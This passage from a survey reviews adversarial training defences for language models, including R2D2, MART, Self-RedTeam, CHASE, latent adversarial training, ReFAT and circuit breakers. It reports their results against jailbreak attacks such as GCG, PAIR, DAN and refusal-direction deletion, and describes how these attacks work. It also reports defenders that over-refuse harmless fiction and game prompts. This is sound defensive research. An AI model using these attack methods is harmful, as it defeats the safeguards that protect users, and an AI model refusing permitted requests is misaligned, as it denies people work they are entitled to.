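In the main experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the Llama 2 7B base model on 300,000 general instructions, with refusals removed, plus 50,000 examples of each kind from WildJailbreak. They then left out some kinds to see what each contributed. The second column of the table covers new jailbreaks made by the same process as the training data. The third covers "Do Anything Now" (DAN) prompts, which people wrote to make chatbots adopt an unrestricted persona.

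| WildJailbreak data added | Plain harmful requests answered | Similar jailbreaks that succeeded | DAN jailbreaks that succeeded | Adversarial harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 66.0% | 0.8% |
| All four kinds | 3.1% | 1.7% | 14.0% | 1.6% |
| Plain only | 1.9% | 57.5% | 43.7% | 1.2% |
| Adversarial only | 20.8% | 2.5% | 16.0% | 2.8% |
| Harmful only | 5.7% | 0.2% | 36.7% | 54.4% |
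| Adversarial harmful only | 32.1% | 1.0% | 44.3% | 54.8% |

Training on plain examples gave little protection against similar jailbreaks, and training on adversarial examples left the model answering a fifth of plain harmful requests. A model that had learned a general rule against helping with harm should refuse plain requests as well as disguised ones, so the adversarial examples alone evidently did not teach that rule.

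The harmless examples prevented severe over-refusal. Without them, the model refused more than half of the harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks. A standard test would not have shown this, because the model refused plain harmless requests that only sound dangerous at similar rates without the examples (10.0%) and with them (8.8%).

Harmless examples also seem to have improved protection against the unfamiliar DAN prompts. When all the training data was adversarial, adding the harmless half lowered the success rate of those prompts from 44.3% to 16.0%. One possible reason is that a model trained only on harmful jailbreaks can learn to refuse anything written in their style, which differs from that of the DAN prompts. Training on both harmful and harmless examples would require the model to respond based on the request itself. The researchers did not test this explanation, and part of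 the difference may come from the larger amount of data.

Training on the full dataset did little harm to the model's general ability. Its win rate on an instruction-following test fell from 75.9% to 74.6%, while its score on MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of ten, rose from 5.84 to 6.29. In smaller mixtures, 2,000 safety examples helped considerably, but the model needed up to 60,000, alongside 150,000 general instructions, to respond correctly to more than 95% of harmful and harmless prompts on average.

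### R2D2 and its changing pool of prompts

Once a model refuses every adversarial prompt in a fixed collection, further training on those prompts does little, even if slightly altered versions would still get harmful responses. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) tried to solve this problem with Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), which keeps updating its prompts during training.

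R2D2 starts with a pool of 180 test cases. Each consists of a prompt $x$ and a harmful opening $t$ that an attacker would want the model to produce. An automated search called GCG changes the text of the prompt bit by bit to make that opening more likely. Every training update then follows the same steps:

1. Draw eight test cases from the pool at random.
2. Run the search on each for five steps against the current model, and keep the improved prompts in the pool.
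3. Compute three losses and update the model's weights to lower their sum.
4. After every 50 updates, reset a random 20% of the pool to keep the prompts varied.

With $r$ as a fixed refusal, the combined loss is

$$L = -\log\bigl(1 - p_\theta(t \mid x)\bigr) \;-\; \log p_\theta(r \mid x) \;+\; L_{\text{instruct}}$$

The first term, the "away" loss, lowers the probability of the harmful opening. It is 2.30 when the model gives that opening a probability of 0.9 and 0.11 when the probability is 0.1, so it matters most while the attack is working. With this term alone, the model could switch to a different harmful opening, so the second term, the "toward" loss, raises the probability of the refusal. $L_{\text{instruct}}$ is the ordinary cross-entropy loss on general instructions and keeps the model useful on other prompts.

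Keeping the pool saves a lot of computation. The search takes about 20 minutes on one A100 graphics processor to build a single prompt from scratch. Mazeika and colleagues trained for 500 updates with eight prompts each, so building every prompt from scratch would have taken about 1,300 processor-hours. The whole training run took 128 processor-hours (16 hours on eight processors).

R2D2 was applied to the Mistral 7B base model, using the same instruction data as an existing chat model, Zephyr 7B. The search that R2D2 trains against succeeded 5.9% of the time on the resulting model, compared with 31.8% on Llama 2 7B Chat and 30.2% on Llama 2 13B Chat. At the time, this was the best result for a defence built into the model itself. Because these comparisons are with another company's models, they don't measure how much R2D2 improved the model it started from.

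Zephyr 7B is the fairer comparison for the R2D2 model, which was more robust than Zephyr against every attack tested. The gains were smaller against attacks unlike the one used in its training, such as PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewriting the request until it works. The two Llama chat models were still more robust than the R2D2 model on average across all the attacks. The R2D2 model scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.5 for Mistral's own chat model, but MT-Bench does not measure over-refusal.

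### MART and an attacker that learns between rounds

R2D2's search starts from a fixed set of requests and alters their wording. A trained attacker model can also write new requests. *MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), an early example of this approach, fine-tuned two copies of the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model, one as the attacker and one as the target, starting from about 1,700 human-written prompts.

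In each round, the attacker receives prompts that worked in the previous round and writes similar ones. The target answers them, and two reward models score each answer for safety and helpfulness. The attacker is then trained on the prompts that drew unsafe answers, while the target is trained on prompts paired with its own safe and helpful answers. A prompt that the target always answers unsafely therefore improves only the attacker. In the last round, the researchers sampled several answers per prompt to find more that were both safe and helpful.

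After four rounds, the target's rate of unsafe answers, as scored by the safety reward model, had fallen from 31.4% to 4.8% on held-out prompts from the original collection and from 26.7% to 6.9% on prompts from another company's dataset. Human raters found a smaller improvement, from 17.2% to 8.0% on the first set and from 12.1% to 4.9% on the second. The same reward model had selected the training data, so its scores probably exaggerated the gain.

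Ge and colleagues also tried replacing the attacker with GCG. Its prompts got many harmful answers from the target in the first round but far fewer after one round of training, and training on them did little to improve safety on ordinary written prompts. The target could easily learn to recognise the strange strings that GCG adds without getting better at anything else.

### Self-play between attacker and defender

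Later methods use reinforcement learning to update both the attacker and the defender continuously. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) present Self-RedTeam, a method in which a single model plays both roles.

Each round begins with a plain request from WildJailbreak, either harmful or harmless. The model first acts as the attacker, reasoning in private and then rewriting the request. It has to make a harmful request look innocent while keeping it harmful, or make a harmless one look suspicious. The model then acts as the defender and answers the rewritten prompt without seeing the attacker's reasoning. A separate classifier decides whether the prompt was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether the answer was a refusal.

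The defender gets one reward for giving a harmless answer and another for refusing only when it should. If each reward is plus or minus one point, the defender scores 2 for refusing a harmful prompt and -2 for giving a harmful answer to it. It scores 2 for helping with a harmless prompt and 0 for refusing it. On an equal mix of prompts, a model that refuses everything averages 1 point, half of what it would score by refusing only the harmful ones. The attacker's score is the negative of the defender's, plus a bonus for keeping the original intent. Training then uses the rewards from both roles to update the shared weights.

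The paper also proves that the defender gives a safe answer to every prompt if the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. If some prompt still got an unsafe answer, the attacker could send that prompt every time, and the defender would then do better by refusing everything, so the game would not be at equilibrium. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training reaches an equilibrium, and "safe" here means safe according to the classifier. A real attacker also explores only a small share of possible prompts.

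Liu and colleagues tested five models with 3 to 14 billion weights. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. "Defender only" uses the same kind of training without an attacker. Both trained versions also learned from the original model's answers to harmless prompts, which protected the quality of ordinary conversation.

| Test | Original model | Defender only | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
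| WildJailbreak jailbreaks that succeeded | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| WildGuardTest jailbreaks that succeeded | 16.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
| DAN jailbreaks that succeeded | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| Adversarial harmless prompts refused | 0.8% | 1.2% | 3.1% |
| Plain harmless prompts that sound dangerous refused | 4.4% | 3.1% | 3.7% |

Self-play protected better than the defender-only version on two of the three jailbreak tests and made no difference on the third. It also slightly increased refusals of adversarial harmless prompts. The defender-only version seems to have been trained on the plain requests without rewriting. If so, the comparison supports training on adversarial prompts in general, but it doesn't show that the attacker has to keep adapting.

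The method takes little compute by the standards of reinforcement learning. Each run took two to four hours on four H200 GPUs. Self-play took 44% to 48% longer than defender-only training, but the two took about the same time when both included the extra examples of harmless conversation.

Private reasoning was important for some models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 47.2% of adversarial harmless prompts after self-play training without private reasoning, compared with 6.4% after training with the full method. On Qwen2.5-14B, the difference was only about two percentage points.

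### Keeping the attacks varied

A trained attacker may find one tactic that works and keep using it. The defender then learns to block that tactic and little else. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the attacker used the same tactic in 86.3% of its attacks against a fixed defender, even when it started from very different requests. Under self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks.

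Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) had less success in *Learning to Attack and Defend*. They alternated between training an attacker model and a separate defender model, and also gave the defender harmless prompts so that it would not be rewarded for refusing everything. The defenders reached competitive levels of safety and kept their general abilities, but the attacks became less varied as training went on. Two recent techniques for preserving variety did not solve the problem. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that the loss of variety may limit protection against unfamiliar attacks.

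Other recent methods vary this design. *MAGIC* (2026) also trains two models in turn, but first trains the attacker on existing attacks because an untrained one is too weak to be useful. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) again uses a single model as both attacker and defender, and has a judge score each answer from 1 (refusal or safe redirection) to 5 (full compliance).

OpenAI has used this approach on a much larger scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes training an attacker with roughly as much compute as the reinforcement learning stage of a production GPT-5 model, then using its attacks to train GPT-5.6. In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training it against many defenders with different weaknesses rewarded it for finding attacks that worked on each one.

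Wallace and colleagues also trained a smaller model against attackers that kept learning and, for comparison, against fixed ones, including one that could test its prompts on the defender first. Self-RedTeam lacks this comparison. The learning attackers produced the most robust defenders on held-out tests. This supports the case for co-training, but the attacks were prompt injections, in which text from a less trusted source tries to override the instructions the model should follow. Resisting them is a different skill from refusing harmful requests, because the model has to work out whose instructions to follow, and the injected instructions may be harmless in themselves.

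### Familiar and unfamiliar attacks

In *CHASE*, Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of whether the training prompts determine what a model learns. Their attacker learned to write jailbreaks by reinforcement learning, without being given any examples. Its reward multiplied a score for getting past the refusal by a score for keeping the original intent, so it could not succeed by making the request harmless. They used its successful prompts to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, first by reinforcement learning and then on the model's best refusals mixed with an equal number of ordinary instructions from Alpaca. They then repeated Llama's training with prompts from PAIR instead and kept everything else the same.

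Both defenders faced five kinds of attack, and a judge scored the answers from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a convincing and specific harmful answer. The defender trained on PAIR prompts improved sharply against PAIR but much less against attacks that work differently. Its average score fell by 28.6%, compared with 43.2% for the defender trained on the discovered prompts.

The effect of the training varied by attack. On one set of requests, the CHASE defender's score (lower is better) against AutoDAN, which recombines and mutates jailbreaks written by people, fell from 0.509 to 0.128. Against PAIR it fell only from 0.705 to 0.565. Against requests translated into languages such as Zulu and Hmong it rose from 0.040 to 0.115, which is still low, but shows that the training slightly weakened an existing defence.

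The broader protection also had serious drawbacks. The CHASE defender refused 55.6% of 250 harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. Liu and colleagues measured a 7.6% refusal rate for the original model on the same set, though the two studies may have judged refusals differently. The defender answered 96% of questions about the privacy of public figures, but only 16% of those about fictional characters and 8% of those set in safe contexts such as games and stories. Its MT-Bench score also dropped from 7.42 to 5.50.

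Markasserithodi and colleagues defend this pattern because so many real jailbreaks use fiction and role-play. The pattern does suggest that the defender learned something more general than how to block individual attacks, but the rule it learned seems closer to "refuse fiction" than to "refuse harm". Several of the test attacks use the same kinds of framing that the paper's attacker discovered, so good results against them do not show that the defender can recognise harmful intent. The defender refused none of 100 held-out Alpaca prompts, but its training had included ordinary prompts from the same source.

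Self-RedTeam avoided most of this over-refusal on the same base model. After self-play, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 5.1% of the harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, slightly fewer than before, while the success rate of DAN jailbreaks fell from 54.0% to 23.9%. This is probably because Self-RedTeam's attacker also disguised harmless requests, whereas the harmless examples in *CHASE* were ordinary instructions. The WildJailbreak ablations also suggest that a model needs harmless examples in a suspicious style to learn that the style itself is not a reason to refuse.

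Self-play also protected against some unfamiliar attacks better than others. For Qwen2.5-14B, PAIR's success rate fell from 21.8% to 10.8% and AutoDAN's from 17.0% to 10.5%. X-Teaming, which spreads a harmful request over several turns of conversation, still succeeded on 66% of 50 requests, compared with 76% before, a difference of only five requests. Self-RedTeam trains on single prompts, so the model gets no training on conversations that become harmful gradually.

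Broad protection may not always require adversarial prompts. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) selects and rescales some of a model's attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens. Trained on plain harmful requests alone, it rejected 96.44% of attacks, compared with 96.58% when the training data also included two families of jailbreaks. Over-refusal was about 10% in both cases. In the WildJailbreak experiment, by contrast, plain requests barely helped against jailbreaks. The two methods differ too much to isolate the reason, but *AttentionSwitch* may use safety mechanisms the model already has, while the WildJailbreak experiment had to build them in a base model.

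Wallace and colleagues ran the hardest tests of generalisation on GPT-5.6. They trained it on the weaker half of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out from training one dataset from each domain and all of agentic coding, in which a model edits files and runs programs. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in every held-out test, and up to 89%. It also resisted every attack that people had written for a public competition, although a grading error recorded one as a success.

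These results are good evidence that training against varied attacks can protect a model in new situations. They are weaker evidence about refusals, because GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks that seek harmful answers and the main results don't include over-refusal rates. For harmful requests, the public experiments suggest that adversarial training carries over to new attacks that share features with the training prompts, but is much less reliable when the attack changes language, extends over several turns or keeps adapting to the model's refusals.

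## Experiments on training with disturbed activations

Searching for adversarial prompts is slow because text changes only in whole tokens, so a search like GCG has to swap tokens and test the results. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) counted 2,565 forward passes for each prompt that R2D2 trains on. Their own method needed only ten forward and ten backward passes per example. It changes the embeddings, which are the vectors that represent tokens inside the model and from which later layers compute their activations. A trainer can shift these vectors by any amount, and the gradient gives the direction that raises the probability of a harmful answer fastest. The saving in money is smaller. *MixAT* (2025), a later comparison of such defences, reports that training a 7B model cost $192 with R2D2 and $20 with the method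 of Xhonneux and colleagues.

One shift might also represent many prompts. An attacker's wording can influence the answer only through the activations it produces. A model that refuses a harmful request under every small shift of its activations should therefore refuse any reworded version whose activations stay within that range. But most shifts in the range don't correspond to any real text, and many jailbreaks may produce activations well outside it.

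### The min-max objective

Let $x$ be a harmful request, $h$ a harmful answer, $r$ a refusal and $\delta$ the disturbance. The training objective is

$$\min_\theta\; \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\; \bigl[\log p_\theta(h \mid x+\delta) - \log p_\theta(r \mid x+\delta)\bigr]$$

where $x+\delta$ means the request with its activations shifted by $\delta$. The inner step looks for the shift that most favours the harmful answer, and the outer step changes the weights so that the model refuses despite it. The bound $\epsilon$ keeps the shift small, because an unlimited one could replace the request with something else entirely. As in R2D2, trainers usually add the ordinary loss on harmless conversations.

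Take a toy model with only two possible answers, a refusal and a harmful answer. The request has the activation $a = (1, 0.5)$, and the rest of the model computes the log-odds of the harmful answer as $w \cdot a$, with $w = (-4, 3)$. The log-odds are −2.5, which is a probability of 7.6%. With $\epsilon = 1$, one iteration goes as follows:

1. The log-odds rise fastest along $w$, which has length 5, so the worst shift is $\delta = w/5 = (-0.8, 0.6)$. It moves the activation to $(0.2, 1.1)$ and the log-odds to 2.5. The harmful answer now has a probability of 92.4%.
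2. With the shift in place, the gradient of the log-odds with respect to $w$ is $(0.2, 1.1)$. A step of size 1 against it changes $w$ to $(-4.2, 1.9)$.

The probability of the harmful answer is now 3.7% without a shift and 80% under the new worst shift. This shift points in a slightly different direction from the previous one, so the trainer has to search again at every iteration. Real models are not linear, so the inner step takes several small moves and shortens $\delta$ whenever it exceeds the bound, a procedure called projected gradient descent. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), for example, used 16 moves.

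The main methods differ in where they act and what they optimise:

| Method | Where it acts | Disturbance | Training target |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAT and CAPO | Token embeddings | Found by gradient search | Refusal more likely, harmful answer less likely |
| Latent adversarial training | Activations at several layers | Found by gradient search | The same |
| ReFAT | Activations at every layer | Deletion of the refusal direction | Refusal more likely |
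| Circuit breakers | Activations at two layers | None | Harmful activations turned away from their original direction |
| Contrastive learning | Activations at chosen layers | None, or from a trained attack module | Harmful activations grouped together, away from harmless ones |

The experiments below, like those with adversarial prompts, mostly test models against jailbreaks straight after training. Vaccine and RepNoise also work on activations, but they are designed to limit the damage from later fine-tuning.

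### Disturbing the embeddings

Xhonneux and colleagues proposed two versions. Continuous adversarial training (CAT) uses the objective above plus a loss on ordinary conversations, and limits each token's shift to between 5% and 10% of the average embedding's length. Their other version, CAPO, needs no ordinary conversations because it compares the model with the original $\theta_0$:

$$\left(\log\frac{p_\theta(r \mid x+\delta)}{p_{\theta_0}(r \mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(h \mid x+\delta)}{p_{\theta_0}(h \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

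This loss is zero once the odds of refusing have grown by a set factor. With $\beta = 0.25$, the disturbed model's odds must reach $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times those of the undisturbed original. Training then stops increasing the odds, which limits how far the model drifts.

These are their 2024 attack success rates on 40 harmful requests:

| Model | GCG: original | CAT | CAPO | PAIR: original | CAT | CAPO |
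|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 70% | 5% | 17.5% | 27.5% | 15% | 0% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 25% | 5% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 87.5% | 17.5% | 20% | 90% | 77.5% | 7.5% |

CAT and CAPO both protected against GCG, although neither used its prompts in training. CAT did much less against PAIR, which rewrites the whole request and probably moves the activations further. The disturbance mattered, because CAPO training without it gave Gemma no protection. Both methods also made answers worse. Mistral's score on MT-Bench, the conversation test, fell from 6.7 to 5.8 with CAT and 5.3 with CAPO. Phi-3 with CAT answered 65% of 40 simple harmless requests, down from 97.5%.

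Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's resistance to shifted embeddings and its resistance to GCG. Their p-value of 0.0075 implies only four data points, all from versions of Gemma, so this is weak evidence that testing with shifted embeddings, which takes less compute, can replace testing with GCG.

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offer a partial explanation of why shifted embeddings help against text. They studied a simplified transformer that learns linear regression from examples in its prompt, and proved an upper bound on its error when an attacker alters those examples. The part of the bound that depends on training is proportional to

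$$\frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4 + \epsilon^4}$$

where the singular values $\sigma_i$ measure how strongly the embedding matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. If they stay fixed, training with a larger $\epsilon$ lowers the bound. But training also sets the singular values, which could change with $\epsilon$, and a regression task has no refusals. The theorem makes the transfer to text plausible without predicting how large it will be.

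### Disturbing later layers

Activations in later layers represent more abstract features than embeddings do, so disturbing them might remove unwanted behaviour more thoroughly. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* by shifting the activations of the prompt's tokens at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, with a separate bound at each layer. They also shifted the embeddings. In the inner step of training, they chose shifts that made a particular harmful answer more likely. Earlier work had chosen disturbances only to make the wanted answer less likely, which protected about as well against some attacks and much worse against others.

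The table shows attack success rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, averaged over three training runs. Refusal training used the same harmful requests and the same loss, but without disturbing the activations.

| Attack | Original | Refusal training | With disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Harmful opening supplied | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| GCG with many example answers | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

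Refusal training accounts for most of the improvement on three of the four attacks. The disturbances contributed most against PAIR, where refusal training alone had made the model less safe. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, but the model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests written in a similar style to the harmful ones. Training with disturbances took nine times as many passes as refusal training. On Llama-2, R2D2 needed over 700 times as many passes as latent adversarial training, but only about 36 times as many GPU hours.

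*Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) applies latent adversarial training to statements about personality, disturbing the model's activations to push it to agree with undesirable ones. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) aims to make the method use fewer computing resources than updating all the weights.

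### Deleting the refusal direction during training

Both searches could be unnecessary if most attacks disturb the same part of the activations. Yu, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, compared activations on harmful requests with and without four kinds of successful jailbreak. On average, each jailbreak moved the activations partly opposite to the refusal direction. Restoring the lost component sharply reduced the success of all four attacks.

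ReFAT deletes the refusal direction from the model's activations on some of the harmful requests during training and trains the model to refuse them anyway. It recalculates the direction every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests, because training changes how the model represents them. After training, the model runs without the deletion.

Yu and colleagues argue that deleting the refusal direction approximates the worst possible disturbance. They tested this by ranking the refusal direction against 99 random directions, and found that refusal directions from the last few layers did nearly as much damage as any. Random directions are a weak comparison, though, because a typical one has little to do with refusal in a space of thousands of dimensions, and a gradient search could still find a more damaging disturbance.

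They tested the defences on 400 harmful requests. The table gives attack success rates for Llama-3-8B and the cost of each training example.

| Defence | GCG | PAIR | Refusal direction deleted | MT-Bench | Forward / backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1% | 29.9% | 53.3% | 7.24 | – |
| Refusal training | 28.3% | 29.1% | 50.8% | 6.85 | 1 / 1 |
| R2D2 | 22.5% | 19.4% | 43.9% | 6.66 | 2,566 / 6 |
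| CAT | 11.8% | 16.1% | 36.5% | 6.94 | 11 / 11 |
| Latent adversarial training | 9.1% | 20.7% | 45.0% | 6.54 | 11 / 11 |
| ReFAT | 13.3% | 11.5% | 10.4% | 6.98 | 1.5 / 1 |

ReFAT's clearest advantage is against deletion of the refusal direction, which is the disturbance it trains on. Against GCG, it did slightly worse than two of the methods that use more compute. It did better against PAIR on Mistral-7B, lowering the attack's success rate from 69.7% to 21.8%, while CAT lowered it to 45.7%. On Gemma-7B, ReFAT lowered the rate from 38.4% to 8.8%. Refusal training was much less useful here than in Sheshadri and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because their version also trained the model directly against harmful answers.

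### Retests of CAT and latent adversarial training

The results from 2024 mostly give success rates for one attack at a time, but a real attacker can try several. *MixAT* therefore counted the model as failing on a request if any of seven tests, ranging from a plain request to GCG, got a harmful answer. It also measured how often models refused 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

The paper's own method combines adversarial prompts with disturbances. It rewrites the harmful request as a persuasive paraphrase, then shifts the paraphrase's embeddings. Half the training examples start from a paraphrase and half from a plain request.

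| Model | Defence | Broken by at least one test | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 90.0% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | CAT | 82.5% | 51.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | Latent adversarial training, released model | 40.0% | 36.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | Latent adversarial training, retrained | 67.5% | 15.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | Paraphrases only | 70.0% | 15.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | Paraphrases and disturbances | 25.0% | 60.0% |
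| Qwen2.5-14B | None | 100.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | CAT | 92.5% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Latent adversarial training, retrained | 75.0% | 21.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Paraphrases and disturbances | 15.0% | 59.6% |

CAT hardly protected either model on this measure, so small shifts around a plain request evidently do not cover most of the prompts an attacker can write. Shifts around a paraphrase cover more of them, but the combined method also made both models refuse about 60% of the harmless prompts, so some of its protection may come from a general reluctance to answer. The researchers could not reproduce the released latent adversarial training model's performance with its public code.

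The over-refusal figures also conflict with those of Yu and colleagues, who reported that the released latent adversarial training model complied with 98.0% of 100 prompts from the same collection. *MixAT* measured 63.6% on all 250. Yu and colleagues used classifiers built to detect harmful answers, which may not reliably recognise a refusal. This casts doubt on ReFAT's compliance rate of 97.6% from the same test. ReFAT's training data also included 150 other prompts from the collection.

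Fu and Wang retested CAT on six models and found large losses in answer quality on some of them. On Mistral-7B, PAIR's success rate fell from 56.0% to 12.2%, but the model's win rate against an older model fell from 91.0% to 15.8%. On Qwen2.5-7B, PAIR's success rate fell from 46.2% to 15.2%, and the win rate fell only from 91.1% to 77.1%.

They then added a penalty, suggested by their theorem, on differences between the embedding matrix's singular values. Vicuna-7B's win rate was 65.1% with the penalty and 36.7% with CAT alone, but PAIR's success rate was also higher with the penalty, at 16.0% compared with 7.8%. The penalty may not have caused these differences, because the new version also gave the safety loss a fifth of its former weight, and changing the penalty's strength had no consistent effect.

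None of these tests shows the most an attacker could achieve. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that people and algorithms fully or substantially broke 12 well-known defences of various kinds by adapting their attacks to each one.

### Turning harmful activations away

Instead of teaching a model to refuse under attack, a trainer can try to disrupt the activations that lead to harmful text. Zou, Phan and colleagues, in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), ran the original model and the model in training on the same harmful and harmless texts. With $a_{\theta_0}$ and $a_\theta$ as the two models' activations, $h$ as a harmful text and $u$ as one whose activations should stay the same, the loss is

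$$L = c_s \max\bigl(0, \cos(a_{\theta_0}(h), a_\theta(h))\bigr) + c_r\,\|a_{\theta_0}(u) - a_\theta(u)\|_2$$

The first term is zero once the new activations are at right angles to the old ones. The second term keeps other activations from changing, including those on refusals if the model already refuses well. Training starts with all the weight on the first term and ends with the two terms weighted equally. The method has no inner search, so it needs no examples of particular attacks. It tends to turn harmful answers into nonsense rather than refusals.

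The attack success rate, averaged over plain requests and nine kinds of attack, fell from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral-7B and from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama-3-8B. An R2D2 version of Mistral averaged 31.7%. MT-Bench scores fell by less than 0.1 point. On ordinary user conversations, the over-refusal rate rose from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama.

In one of the most striking results, Zou and colleagues reported success rates of only 15.7% and 9.6% on two models for attacks that optimise the embeddings without a bound. Within weeks, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) showed in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* that a better search raised these rates to 57.2% and 51.7%, and that sampling up to 20 answers per request brought both to 100%. The same attack broke every ordinary chat model they tried. It requires access to the model's internals, so it matters more for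 released weights than for a fine-tuning service.

The circuit-breaker loss specifies which direction harmful activations should leave but not where they should go. Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, added a destination. For a harmful text with old activation $a$ and new activation $a'$, their loss is

$$\max\bigl(0,\; d(a', \bar a') - d(a', a) + m\bigr)$$

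where $d$ is a distance, $\bar a'$ is the average new activation on harmful texts in the batch and $m$ is a margin. If $a'$ is 3 units from the average and 5 from its old position, a margin of 4 gives a loss of 2. Training therefore draws harmful activations together and away from where they were. A matching term keeps harmless activations near their old positions and away from the harmful group, and a KL penalty keeps the model's predictions on harmless text close to the original's. One variant also inserts a small attack module at a random layer to produce harder harmful examples.

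On Llama-3-8B, GCG's success rate was 31.3% for the original model, 2.9% with circuit breakers and 0% with either version of the new method. Against embedding attacks, the result depended almost entirely on the judge:

| Defence | StrongREJECT judge | HarmBench judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.2% | 100.0% |
| Circuit breakers | 29.3% | 90.2% |
| Contrastive | 12.2% | 65.9% |
| Contrastive with attack module | 4.9% | 75.6% |

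Simko and colleagues attribute the gap to the HarmBench judge, which often counts an answer as harmful because of its opening, even if the rest is nonsense. This is a particular problem for defences that work by making answers incoherent. Accuracy on maths problems fell only from 75.4% to 74.3%, or to 74.9% with the attack module. Mistral remained more vulnerable than Llama. Training with the module took up to 12 hours on one H200 GPU.

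### Activation losses and the mechanisms they produce

A low loss on activations does not prove that the model learned the intended mechanism. If a model rotated its harmful activations by 90 degrees and its later layers adapted to read the rotated activations, the circuit-breaker term would be zero and the harmful answers would be unchanged. Many answers became nonsense, so training did more than this, but that result does not show which change was responsible.

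Zou and colleagues examined Llama-3-8B's activations when its answer began with a harmful opening. As intended, the activations from layer 10 onwards turned sharply away from the original model's before the model generated any text of its own. They also often became much longer, although the loss does not control length. The change in direction, the extra length or both could be disrupting the answer. Protection also depended on how closely the training examples matched the type of harm in the test, so the model had not learned to disrupt harmful text in general.

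In the same study's tests on Mistral, a small classifier that read the original model's activations and stopped harmful answers did nearly as well as retraining with circuit breakers. Attack success across five tests averaged 14.3% with the classifier and 11.2% with circuit breakers, and over-refusal was similar. However, none of the attacks targeted the classifier. The original model's activations evidently already distinguished much of the harmful text, so circuit breakers may rely on that distinction rather than create a new one.

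A model's behaviour can also show that it has learned an unintended rule. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that their models and R2D2 tended to refuse requests phrased as commands, like those in the training data, and to answer politely worded ones, whether or not the request was harmful. R2D2 even refused "Tell me a story". ReFAT's remaining failures often involved prompts that made the model answer in another language or in very informal English. The model had been trained to refuse without the measured refusal direction, but whatever it used instead worked less well in some languages and styles.

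## Hardening a model before release, and tests of how long the protection lasts

A developer who releases a model's weights has to harden the model beforehand, because anyone who downloads the weights can fine-tune it without safety examples or drift penalties.

Extra refusal training does not protect a model against later harmful fine-tuning. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on refusals to 10,000 harmful requests and then fine-tuned it on 1,000 harmful examples. A classifier scored the harmfulness of its answers at 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.47 for the ordinary chat model after the same fine-tuning. Training against jailbreaks may not help either. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tested several models after five kinds of harmful fine-tuning. Jailbreaks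 succeeded 72.5% of the time against the ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 84.8% against a version trained with circuit breakers to resist them.

Rosati and colleagues set four conditions for a hardened model. It should resist harmful fine-tuning for as many training steps as possible, keep its abilities, resist harmful data that the developer did not train on, and still learn harmless tasks. A developer could achieve resistance alone by replacing the weights with random noise, but the model would be useless.

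### Four kinds of loss

Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, reviewed fifteen hardening methods and sorted their losses into four templates. All of them start from an ordinary alignment loss,

$$L_{\text{align}}(\theta) = L_{\text{safe}}(\theta) + L_c(\theta)$$

where $L_{\text{safe}}$ is the loss on refusals of harmful requests and $L_c$ is the loss on ordinary tasks. A third quantity is the harmful loss $L_h$, the loss on harmful answers, which harmful fine-tuning tries to lower. Most of the methods try to keep the model safe by holding $L_h$ high or preserving refusals. The others let $L_h$ fall but try to make $L_c$ rise with it, so that an attacker ends up with a model that is harmful but not much use.

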